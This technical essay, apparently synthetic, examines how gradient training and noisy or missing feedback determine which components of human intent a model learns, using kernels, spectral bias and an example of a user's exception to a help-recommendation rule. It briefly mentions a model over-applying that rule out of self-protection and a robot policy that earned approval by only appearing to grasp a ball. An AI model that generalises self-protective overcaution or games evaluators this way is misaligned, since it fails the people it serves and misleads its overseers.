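# Which components of human intent survive training on imperfect feedback

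## Human intent as a target with large and small components

Developers shape the behaviour of AI models largely through human judgements. People write example answers, rate a model's replies or pick the better of two, and training adjusts the model to fit. These judgements are an imperfect record of what people want, because raters get tired, share misconceptions and leave things unsaid. Models still learn much of what the raters meant. The question is whether they learn only the broad patterns or also the exceptions, the fine distinctions and the values that few people hold.

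An assistant that talks with people about their troubles is an everyday example. Its supervisors want it to suggest professional help when someone describes serious distress. They also want it to adjust for context, for example by not advising someone who has just mentioned a weekly therapy appointment to find a therapist. One user, Ana, has heard that advice for years and wants plain conversation without it. The broad rule affects most of these conversations, the adjustment affects a fair number, and Ana's exception affects hardly any. A model will very probably learn the rule, even from noisy ratings, but it is much less clear whether it will learn the adjustment and the exception.

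Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) raise a concern like this in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Their example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They suggest a model that learned to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person might pick up a broader trait of putting its own protection ahead of the person's needs.

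### Intent, feedback and training

The intent, or target, is the function f∗ that the supervisors would want the model to compute. For each input x, such as a conversation so far, f∗(x) is the right output. It helps to treat the output as a single number, such as how strongly the reply should recommend professional help. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the related phrase "intent alignment" for the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. The function f∗ is narrower because it covers only outputs, not what the system is trying to do.

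Feedback means the labels, ratings or comparisons that training uses. The supervisor is the person or model that produces the feedback, and the student is the model that learns from it.

A large language model first learns to predict text during pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest version, people supply the answers they want, called labels, and gradient descent changes the model's parameters in small steps that reduce the mismatch between its outputs and those labels.

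Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). First, people judge the model's outputs, often by choosing between two. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each output a score that fits those choices. Under the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher, typically with a penalty for moving far from its starting behavior. A fine distinction in people's judgments can therefore be lost either when the reward model learns from their choices or when the original model is trained on the reward model's scores.

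Asking which parts of human intent survive training requires a way to divide it into parts. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) divide it from the person's side, assuming that a person values a piece of behaviour by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. The mathematics of learning suggests another division, from the learner's side. In both, a component is one of the independent patterns whose weighted sum makes up the intent.

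### Kernels and eigenfunctions

Suppose a supervisor corrects the assistant's reply to a message about grief. Training on that correction also changes the assistant's replies to other messages. It might change the reply to a message about a break-up a good deal, and the reply to a question about tax hardly at all. A kernel is a function that gives, for any two inputs, how much training on one changes the output on the other.

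When training corrects every input at once, raising the output for some and lowering it for others, each correction spills over to other inputs, so the resulting change usually has a different shape from the pattern of corrections. For certain patterns, the change has the same shape and differs only in scale. Such a pattern is an eigenfunction of the kernel, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue.

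Suppose grief and break-up messages are equally common, and a correction on either one moves its own reply by 1 and the other reply by 0.9. Raising both replies moves each by (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Raising one and lowering the other moves each by only (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05 in its intended direction, because the spillover from each correction nearly cancels the other correction. Both patterns keep their shape, so both are eigenfunctions. The pattern that is the same for both messages has an eigenvalue nineteen times that of the pattern that distinguishes them.

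In symbols, φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if the average of K(x, x′)φ(x′) over the inputs x′ equals λφ(x) for every x. Because the average is taken over the data, the eigenfunctions depend on both the data and the model. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) makes this explicit. If break-up messages fall to a tenth of the traffic in the example, the smaller eigenvalue drops from 0.05 to about 0.017, and its eigenfunction becomes concentrated almost entirely on the break-up message.

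The standard choice for neural networks is the neural tangent kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a very small change in the parameters. To compute it, one lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the output on the first input, does the same for the second, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products.

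This kernel can change as a network trains, so mathematics that assumes a fixed kernel is an approximation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning behaves much like learning with a fixed kernel if a penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close enough to the pretrained one. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which language model fine-tuning did not behave this way.

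The eigenfunctions are useful because any intent that the kernel can express is a weighted sum of them. A running example with three components will carry much of the later argument:

f∗(x) = 1.0 φ₁(x) + 0.3 φ₂(x) + 0.1 φ₃(x)

| Component | In the everyday case | Size | Eigenvalue | Share of the intent's mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | The broad rule | 1.0 | 1 | 90.9% |
| φ₂ | The adjustment for context | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8.2% |
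| φ₃ | Ana's exception | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9% |

The patterns are independent in the sense that the product of any two averages to zero over the data. Each pattern also has a mean square of 1, so the mean square of the whole target is the sum of the squared sizes, 1.10. A model that learns the rule perfectly and nothing else has a mean squared error of 0.10. A model that misses only Ana's exception has an error of 0.01, which would barely change an average score. A size of 0.1 can describe either a slight shift in every conversation or a full one-point change in one conversation out of a hundred.

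Each component has a size in the feedback, and its learned fraction is the share of that size, from 0 to 1, that the trained model reproduces. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) calls the corresponding quantity "learnability" and derives it for kernel regression, where a larger eigenvalue means a larger fraction. Gradient training also tends to learn large-eigenvalue components first, which is known as spectral bias.

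The example simplifies by giving each human description (rule, adjustment, exception) its own eigenfunction. A real exception may be spread over many eigenfunctions, some easy to learn and some hard.

### Four meanings of "dominant"

The claim that training keeps the dominant parts of the intent and loses the rest is ambiguous, because "dominant" can mean large in the intent, easy to learn, frequent in the data, or shared by most people. In the running example, the larger components are also easier to learn, but this need not be true.

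The size of each component depends on the intent, while the kernel determines how easily that component is learned. Canatar and colleagues (2020) separated the two in an experiment on handwritten digits. The eigenvalues were very similar for telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9, but the same kernel needed fewer examples for 0 and 1, whose target had more of its weight in the large-eigenvalue patterns. An intent with a lot of weight in small-eigenvalue patterns would be hard to learn however much people cared about it.

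Features that appear more frequently in the training data are often easier to learn. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) prove in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that, in linear networks, features of larger data clusters have larger eigenvalues. In one of their image datasets, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds of each type appear against the matching background. In a small nonlinear network, the features with large eigenvalues identified the background, although the intended task was to classify the bird.

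A component can also be easy to learn without being more frequent. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data in which every example contained two features. One indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the other 85% of the time but with a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than a statistically optimal classifier would. The networks were small and the data synthetic, and the paper's further tests used images, so the result is little guide to how large such an effect is in language models.

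In the fourth sense, a component is large if many people share it. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used a language model to infer the reasons behind 18,319 choices between chatbot answers. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which the researchers reduced to 21 categories covering more than 89% of them. Clarity appeared in 48% of the choices. This is decent evidence that a few broad preferences recur, but the procedure dropped any category found in under 1% of the data, so it could hardly have shown that rare preferences matter. Preferences also varied by topic, with humour mattering very little in questions about computing and rather more in questions about the arts.

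Frequency is a poor guide to importance. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies across 308,210 conversations. Five of them, led by helpfulness and professionalism, made up nearly 24% of all occurrences, while three quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04%. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations, and values such as harm prevention were more prominent in those. Few people would call harm prevention minor just because it seldom comes up. These counts measure the values Claude expressed, as judged by other Claude models, and not what anyone intended.

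The claim that training keeps the dominant parts of human intent is nearly true by definition if "dominant" means easy to learn. If it means a large part of the intent, the claim is empirical and can be false.

### Three kinds of flaw in feedback

Feedback on an input x can be written as y = f∗(x) + b(x) + ε. The term ε is random error from slips of attention that differ from one rating to the next. It averages out over many independent ratings. If single ratings are off by about 1 point, the mean of 100 is off by about 0.1, which is the size of the third component in the running example, and the mean of 10,000 is off by about 0.01.

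The term b(x) is systematic error, which follows a pattern and persists no matter how many ratings one collects. Casper and colleagues (2023) note that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. For instance, annotators told to pick text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers. Lang and Forré (2025) cite the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball, because from their angle it looked like a grasp. In Lang and Forré's account, such evaluators have the right values but apply them to a mistaken belief about what happened. A student that fits this feedback perfectly learns the error along with the intent.

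Other parts of intent never appear in the feedback. Askell and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programmer who wants the assistant to stay in the same coding language and would not think to say so. Similarly, when a rater compares two replies that both recommend a therapist, the choice gives no information about whether to recommend one. Missing feedback also has a different effect from wrong feedback. Training pushes against Ana's exception if raters judge her conversations by the general rule. If no rater ever sees a conversation like hers, the feedback does not directly affect the exception, and the result depends on pretraining and on how training on other cases generalizes.

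### Three kinds of small component

A fine-grained correction, such as the therapy appointment, changes the right answer only in particular cases. Everyone may agree on the correction, and a single careful supervisor could teach it.

An idiosyncratic value belongs to one person or a few people and differs from the common pattern. Training that pools everyone's ratings can lose it even if every rating is flawless. The model also needs some sign of whom it is talking to, since Ana's message may be word for word the same as a stranger's. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's reward into a shared part and a personal deviation. On two real preference datasets, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions of users' choices. In one of them, removing it changed accuracy by −0.0007, with an uncertainty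 of 0.0019. The method did recover strong personal tastes that the researchers had planted in artificial data, so it would probably have detected equally strong tastes in the real data. The results do not rule out weaker ones, such as Ana's.

It can be hard to tell whether a very small component is a value. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) splits preferences into thousands of independent directions and leaves open whether the last hundred are mostly noise or "meaningful subtleties".

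The particular content of human values as a whole is small in a different sense, relative to the range of things a model could learn that would fit the same feedback. It need not be an exception or a minority view, since nearly everyone might share it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues (2025) argue that following human values may take many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions, whereas a simpler heuristic could produce compliant behavior on most training inputs. They cite a result from Bayesian statistics, that inference can favor a simpler and less accurate solution while data are limited, as a proof of concept for neural networks. Evidence about Ana does not settle this larger worry, because a model could lose every personal preference and still keep the values people have in common, or it could learn thousands of exceptions on top of a heuristic that nobody intended.

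## Why gradient descent learns some components before others

A model trained by gradient descent learns some components of its target faster than others. If the model's kernel stays fixed during training, a short calculation gives the speed for each component. To separate the effect of training from the effect of bad feedback, we assume for now that the labels record the intent exactly.

### The speed of each component

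Let f(x) be the model's current output for input x. Training reduces the squared loss, which is half the average of (f(x) − f∗(x))² over the training inputs. The calculation is easiest if the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, which makes training a continuous process called gradient flow. Training time t is then the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

Under gradient flow, each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The slope is an average over the training inputs x′ of the error at x′ times the parameter's effect on f(x′). The parameter's change then moves the output at any input x in proportion to its effect on f(x). Adding this up over all parameters gives

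df(x)/dt = − average over x′ of K(x, x′) × [f(x′) − f∗(x′)]

Here K is the neural tangent kernel.

The error f − f∗ is itself a weighted sum of eigenfunctions. Call the weight on φᵢ eᵢ. Averaging the kernel against φᵢ only multiplies φᵢ by its eigenvalue λᵢ, so each weight changes independently of the others:

deᵢ/dt = −λᵢ eᵢ, and so eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0) × exp(−λᵢ t)

If the model's outputs start at zero, the learned fraction of component i at time t is therefore 1 − exp(−λᵢ t). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived this solution for very wide neural networks. In the running example it gives these numbers:

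| Training time t | Rule (λ = 1) | Adjustment (λ = 0.1) | Ana's exception (λ = 0.01) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | below 0.000001 |

By t = 20 the squared error has fallen by more than 99%, so a developer who watches only the average error would see little reason to continue. But Ana's exception accounts for 80% of the remaining error. The model learns nearly all of the exception by t = 500, which takes 25 times as long. Under these assumptions, the model learns small-eigenvalue components later and misses them only if training stops too soon. As a rough rule, by time t the model has learned most of any component whose eigenvalue is well above 1/t and very little of any component whose eigenvalue is well below it.

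The output for the person concerned can get worse before it gets better. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is Ana's, and φ₃ is concentrated in those conversations, where it cancels the rule, so the right output is about 0. If we ignore the adjustment, the model's output there starts at 0 and climbs to about 0.95 near t = 5, as the model learns the rule. It is still 0.82 at t = 20 and returns almost to 0 by t = 500.

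In the formula, the learned fraction of a component does not depend on the component's size. If Ana's exception were ten times as large, the model would still have learned only 18% of it at t = 20. But the average error would be much higher, so the developer would be more likely to notice it and keep training.

Bigger steps help only up to a point. With step size s, each step multiplies the error in component i by 1 − sλᵢ. If s exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the model overshoots by more each time on the component with that eigenvalue, and training diverges. In the running example, a step size of 1 teaches the model the whole rule in one step, but the model still needs 69 steps to learn half of Ana's exception. So the ratio between the eigenvalues matters more than their absolute level. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) used the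 same limit to predict the largest workable step size on real image datasets. The prediction was very accurate when they trained only the last layer of a network, but less accurate and usually too low when they trained every layer.

### When the kernel stays fixed

All of this relies on the kernel K staying the same during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in the limit of an infinitely wide network. In wider networks, each hidden unit's activity changes less during training, but the many small changes together still let the network learn. In one of their experiments, the kernel of a network 10,000 units wide stayed almost fixed over 200 training steps, while the kernel of a network 500 units wide grew noticeably.

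Jacot and colleagues also measured eigenvalues on 512 images of handwritten digits. The largest three were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction was almost constant across the images, so learning it mostly sets the average output. The formula implies that a network would learn half of that component by t = 15, and half of the next two by about t = 640 and t = 890. To check the formula, they trained networks on a target that differed from the networks' initial output only by a multiple of the second eigenfunction. Wider networks followed the predicted exponential curve more closely.

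Small-eigenvalue components are often the noisier ones, so stopping training early lets a network fit the main pattern while leaving out much of the noise. But if a small, real part of the intent lies in those components, early stopping leaves out much of that too.

Language models used in practice are far from infinitely wide, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel only under some conditions. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect a learning order, but experiments are needed to show whether ordinary networks follow it.

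### Sine waves and photographs

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) ran what is probably the clearest test, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves from 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The waves had frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50, and the researchers measured how much of each wave the network had learned as training went on. When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network learned them from lowest frequency to highest.

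In a second version, the amplitudes rose with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, but the network still learned the slow waves first. The formula predicts this order if low frequencies have large eigenvalues. A component of human intent can therefore be large and still be learned late.

The high frequencies were also more fragile. When Rahaman and colleagues changed the trained network's parameters in random directions, the high frequencies deteriorated much more than the low ones. This makes it worth checking whether a model's late-learned exceptions are lost first when developers train it on something else, but does not prove that they are, because further training does not change parameters at random.

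Photographs are harder to study, because nobody can compute the frequencies of a function that takes thousands of pixel values as input. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, got around this in two ways. The first used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They softened the training labels by an amount that rose and fell like a wave as the overall magnitude of an image's pixel values increased, and checked how well the network's predictions on new images followed the wave. Networks picked up slow waves almost immediately, but did not pick up sufficiently fast ones within 250 passes through the data, so for practical purposes those were lost. Wider networks learned a given fast wave more readily.

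The second method needed no change to the labels. The researchers blended one image into another and recorded how abruptly the network's output changed. On CIFAR-10, the changes became more abrupt between images of different classes as training proceeded, and smoother between images of the same class. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, changes between classes also became more abrupt. Changes within a class became smoother in some types of network and more abrupt in others, though this increase was slower than the one between classes. The more accurate CIFAR-10 networks had a larger difference in smoothness between same-class and different-class blends.

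So a good classifier makes sharp distinctions where the labels require them, and training adds much of that sharpness over time. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also found that one ImageNet network's output varied more abruptly within diverse classes than within uniform ones. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, by Ricci, Merger and Goldt, reports a related order in simple image classifiers, which first use correlations between pairs of pixels and only later use the information that encodes edges.

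These networks used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, rather than squared loss. This makes the results somewhat more relevant to reward models, which normally use a loss from the same family. But an exception like Ana's means something to people, unlike a wave over pixel magnitudes. The image experiments make it plausible that a language model would learn such an exception late, but they provide little evidence of how late.

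### Broad categories before fine ones

Research on deep linear networks comes closer to meaningful distinctions. Each layer in these networks only multiplies its input by a table of weights. Stacking layers adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations for a network that learns the properties of things. In their small example, the things are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, and each of the four has a property of its own, such as being able to fly or having petals. The data split into independent patterns, or modes. One separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another flowers from trees. Each mode has a strength s, which measures how much of the data it explains.

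In a network with two layers of weights, the learned amount a of a mode is a product of weights from both layers. Both start near zero, and each grows in proportion to the other, so learning is very slow at first and then speeds up. The learned amount follows da/dt = (2/τ) × a × (s − a), where s is the strength of the mode and τ is a constant time scale. Learning a mode almost completely from a small initial value ε takes about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε). With ε = 0.001, modes of strength 1, 0.3 and 0.1 take about 7τ, 19τ and 46τ. A network with a single layer takes about τ × ln(s/ε), or 7τ, 6τ and 5τ, so it learns all three at nearly the same time.

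Saxe and colleagues proved that broad distinctions are stronger than fine ones in data with a tree-like structure, where related things inherit most of their properties from a common ancestor. For example, the difference between animals and plants shows up in many properties of many things, while the difference between a canary and a robin shows up in few. A deep linear network therefore learns the broad distinctions first, as young children usually do.

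Once the network has learned to separate animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it begins to predict that a salmon can fly, because an animal in the data can. No training example shows a salmon flying. The prediction rises, then falls as the network learns to separate birds from fish. The same overshoot occurs in Ana's conversation, where the model applies the rule to her before it learns the exception. If training stops before the model learns the finer distinction, it keeps the mistake.

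In a deep linear network that starts from tiny weights, a component's strength in the data determines how fast the network learns it, so small components are learned slowly. In kernel terms, the eigenvalue of a mode grows as the network learns that mode. This differs from the fixed-kernel account, in which a component's size has no effect on the fraction of it that has been learned.

*Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2022) helps explain why the two accounts disagree. Saxe and colleagues had assumed that the inputs vary equally in all directions, so the inputs could not affect the order of learning. Hacohen and Weinshall dropped that assumption and proved that a deep linear network with wide enough layers learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, whatever the labels are. They found signs of this in ordinary image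 networks too, mainly early in training. When they made the inputs vary equally in all directions, different networks still learned the examples in a similar order, though less consistently, so other factors must contribute. They guess that the inputs determine the order early in training and that other factors do so later.

Which account fits better affects how a supervisor can get the assistant to learn a slow component sooner. More conversations like Ana's should help under either account, including the kernel account, where the eigenvalue depends on how common such inputs are. Stronger corrections on the same number of examples would speed up learning of her exception only if training behaves more like the network of Saxe and colleagues.

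Their theory also allows for small categories that a network never learns. When they embedded categories in random background features, the network could find one only if enough items shared enough features. At a moderate level of noise, it can find a category of 40 items out of 1,000 that share 40 features out of 1,600, but not one of 20 items that share 20 features. More training time would not help in the second case, because the cause is noise in the data.

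### General features before particular images

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones from pure noise, provide recent evidence of the same kind. With a limited training set, a diffusion model first learns to produce convincing new images and, if training continues for much longer, begins to copy its training images. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) traced this delay to the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel on the noisy training images. The eigenvalues form two groups. The large ones correspond to general features of the images, and the small ones to details of how particular training images differ from their noisy copies. The gap between the groups widens as the training set grows, which delays the copying further.

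The researchers tested this on small grayscale photographs of faces. They computed what a very wide network would produce if it had learned only the components with the largest eigenvalues, then gradually included more. The faces were blurry with few components, sharp and new with an intermediate number, and copies of the training images with all of them. Varying the number of components corresponds roughly to stopping training at different times.

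They then trained an ordinary network of finite width, whose kernel changed during training. The two groups of eigenvalues remained visible throughout. A penalty that suppressed the small-eigenvalue group kept the share of copied images at zero over 10,000 training steps, compared with about half without the penalty, and did not increase the error on new images. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a correlation between eigenvalues and timing, and suggests that the fixed-kernel account can hold despite some change in the kernel.

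Losing the second group improves an image generator, because copies of training images are unwanted. A personal value is more like a particular example than a general feature, so the same delay could be harmful for values. But the parallel is limited. Urfin and colleagues show that the second group arises because training presents each image many times with different noise, and ordinary training on labels has no such group. Their result supports the general order of learning, from large eigenvalues to small, but it does not predict a sharp gap between common and personal values in a model that learns from ratings.

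### Where the order changes or disappears

Whether a neural network tends to learn smooth patterns first depends partly on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Most of the networks above used ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

Yang and Salman calculated eigenvalues for networks whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. On such inputs, each eigenfunction is a pattern formed by multiplying some of the entries, and patterns that multiply more entries count as more complex. With ReLU and two hidden layers, the simplest pattern, a constant output, made up more than 80% of the variation among randomly initialized networks. Replacing ReLU with an S-shaped function (erf) weakened the preference for simple patterns, and larger initial weights weakened it further. In a 32-layer erf network with large weights,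 all the nonzero eigenvalues were equal, so by the formula above, the network would learn the corresponding patterns at the same speed. It would never learn patterns that stay the same when every entry changes sign, because their eigenvalues were zero.

That extreme case applies to training only the last layer. Yang and Salman proved only a weak ordering for training all layers as well. Among patterns that multiply an even number of entries, and separately among those that multiply an odd number, a more complex pattern never has a larger eigenvalue than a simpler one. The two eigenvalues may be equal, so the theorem does not guarantee that the more complex pattern is learned later. In their experiments, training all layers usually worked better for complex patterns than training only the last one, and more depth helped with them up to a point, after which it hurt. A developer who trains only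 the last layer will probably miss more of the fine structure than one who trains all layers.

In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) removed the bias by changing the activation function. They showed that in a simplified one-layer ReLU network, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so doubling the width multiplies the ratio by 16. (Wider image classifiers still learned a given fast wave more easily, perhaps because much of the growing ratio comes from finer patterns that a narrow network cannot express.) With a tent-shaped activation function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, the ratio stays bounded. They then trained networks on a sum of three sine waves. Networks with ReLU or tanh, another standard function, learned the slow wave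 first, while networks with the tent function showed no such order.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) looked at the functions that networks represent before any training, and also found that the bias depends on the activation function, the size of the weights and the depth. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues later used an algorithm to search for activation functions suited to particular tasks. The new functions favoured more complex patterns and did better than ReLU on several kinds of problem, including tabular data and cases where networks tend to pick up a misleading shortcut.

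The training method also has some influence on this bias. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), which applies neural networks to a problem in physics, theory predicts a stronger bias with smooth activation functions, small learning rates and plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative that adapts the step size for each parameter, should in principle weaken the bias, but in practice does not remove it. The networks in that paper still favoured smooth outputs when trained with Adam, and the bias also appeared in Rahaman and colleagues' sine-wave experiments, which used Adam.

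Whether a pattern is smooth depends on the kernel, so a pattern that looks jagged to a person can still be smooth in this sense. Rahaman and colleagues showed this by placing inputs along a closed, flower-shaped curve. The target was always the same rapid wave along the curve, but networks learned it much more easily when the flower had more petals. On a circle, neighbouring peaks and troughs of the wave lie close together. Adding petals changes where those points sit in the plane, so the network can reproduce the wave with a function that varies more slowly across the plane.

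The same holds for messages. A stranger's request for comfort and Ana's may differ by only a few words but call for opposite replies, so her exception looks like a very abrupt change. If the model has a feature that marks users who have heard enough about therapy, correcting its reply to one of Ana's messages will also change its replies to her others, and will hardly affect its replies to the stranger. Her exception then has a much larger eigenvalue than it would if the model had to learn how to reply to each of her messages separately. Whether such a feature exists before fine-tuning depends largely on pretraining.

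## How noisy and limited feedback decides which components can be recovered

The learning speeds above assume an unlimited supply of accurate labels. In practice, a model trains on a fixed number of examples and can fit all of them and still miss part of the intent. Label noise then limits how much of what it does learn is worth keeping.

### What a given number of examples can teach

Many functions agree on any limited set of training examples but differ elsewhere. If a few of Ana's conversations are in the data, the model could fit them with her exception or with a mixture of other patterns that happens to match on those inputs. The kernel determines how much each pattern contributes to the fit, and most of the contribution comes from patterns with large eigenvalues.

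Simon and colleagues worked out the consequences for kernel ridge regression. This method fits the labels using a fixed kernel, with an optional penalty (the ridge) that discourages a close fit. Without a ridge, it gives the function that fixed-kernel gradient descent reaches if training runs to the end. Averaged over possible training sets, the learned fraction of component i is then approximately

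λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

where κ is the same for every component and falls as the number of examples grows. A component is half learned when its eigenvalue equals κ. With κ = 0.05, the model learns 0.95 of the rule, 0.67 of the adjustment and 0.17 of Ana's exception, and further training on the same examples changes nothing.

Without a ridge, κ is the number that makes the learned fractions of all the kernel's components add up to n, the number of examples. The sum includes patterns that have no part in the intent. Suppose the kernel in the running example has 1,000 such patterns, each with an eigenvalue of 0.005:

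| Examples | κ | Rule | Adjustment | Ana's exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 93 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 336 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 821 | 0.0011 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With 93 examples, the irrelevant patterns take up about 91 of the 93 available units. Without them, three examples would be enough to learn all three components.

The formula for the learned fraction is an approximation, but Simon and colleagues proved that learnability summed over all components exactly equals the number of examples if there is no ridge, and is smaller if there is one. They call this a conservation law. It holds for any kernel because n labels can only determine a function within an n-dimensional family. They illustrated it with ten points on a circle, training on some of them and using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The ten learned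 fractions added up to the number of training points, exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

So components compete for data, and raising one component's eigenvalue can only make it easier to learn and the others harder. A single exception takes up little, at most one example's worth of learnability. But if a million users each have an exception unrelated to anyone else's, 100,000 ratings can't teach a fixed-kernel model more than a tenth of them on average, even if the model learns nothing else. Exceptions that resemble each other take up less in total, since a few components may cover many people.

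Each new example helps half-learned components most, because the gain is proportional to the learned fraction times the unlearned fraction. At κ = 0.05, this product is 0.05 for the rule, 0.22 for the adjustment and 0.14 for Ana's exception.

A pattern that people can describe in one sentence may still take a very large number of examples to learn. Simon and colleagues give the example of parity, where the input is a string of +1s and −1s and the target depends on whether the number of +1s is odd or even. They show that, for the kernel of any fully connected network, the number of examples needed roughly doubles with each entry added to the string. With 21 entries, reducing the mean squared error from 1 to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples.

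Limited data and limited training time have similar effects, because stopping early acts much like adding a ridge penalty. Simon and colleagues found two regimes for the kinds of eigenvalues common in practice. Early in training, κ is about one divided by the training time, and extra examples make little difference. Later, κ depends on the number of examples and changes little with further training. If a model keeps missing an exception, the remedy is therefore more training in the first regime and more data in the second.

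Simon and colleagues checked the learned fractions against ordinary networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, on artificial data and on pairs of classes from two image collections, and found good agreement. But the derivation treats eigenfunction values as independent Gaussian variables, which poorly describes a pattern that is near zero for almost everyone. If one conversation in a hundred is Ana's, a random sample of 93 has a 39% chance of containing none of hers. An average learned fraction of 0.17 could then combine very different outcomes for samples with and without her conversations.

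### When dropping a correction is the best guess

Now add random error. Suppose a component has size a, and the feedback shows it as a plus an error with standard deviation s. If the model reproduces a fraction c of what the feedback shows, its average squared error on that component is

(1 − c)² a² + c² s²

The first term is the part of the correction that the model leaves out, and the second is the noise that it copies. The total is smallest at c = a² / (a² + s²). For Ana's exception, with a = 0.1, two levels of noise give very different answers:

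| | s = 0.3 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned fraction | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Error if the model drops the exception | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Error if the model copies the feedback in full | 0.090 | 0.0025 |
| Error at the best fraction | 0.009 | 0.002 |

In the noisy case (s = 0.3), copying the feedback on the exception is nine times as bad as ignoring it, and the statistically best choice is to drop almost all of the exception. At the same noise level, the best fraction to keep is 0.92 for the rule and 0.5 for the adjustment. In the less noisy case (s = 0.05), the model should keep most of the exception. If single ratings are off by about 1 point and nothing else interferes, reaching s = 0.3 takes 11 ratings and reaching s = 0.05 takes 400, about 36 times as many.

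The fraction of the exception that the model should keep doesn't depend on how much Ana's wishes matter. Giving her component more weight multiplies both terms of the error equally, which leaves the best fraction unchanged but justifies spending more on better feedback. The best fraction does shift if one kind of mistake is worse than the other, for example if lecturing Ana is a nuisance but failing to suggest help to a stranger is dangerous.

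A component's size a isn't known in advance. Kernel regression in effect uses the eigenvalue λ in place of a², since the fraction it learns, λ / (λ + κ), has the same form as the best fraction. This works well in the running example because each component's squared size is about equal to its eigenvalue. But if Ana's exception had size 1, the best fraction at s = 0.3 would be 0.92, while a kernel with κ = 0.09 would still learn only 0.1 of the exception. Almost all of that loss would come from a kernel that suits the intent badly rather than from the noise, and a different model could avoid it.

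Tuning also can't determine whether a component of the feedback comes from the intent or from a bias the raters share. Suppose the intent includes 0.1 φ₃ and the raters are accurate. The feedback would be the same if the intent lacked that component and the raters shared a bias of exactly 0.1 φ₃. Training would produce the same model in both cases, but the model would match the intent only in the first. More ratings from the same people wouldn't help. The developer needs other information, such as what Ana says when asked directly or what mistakes raters tend to make.

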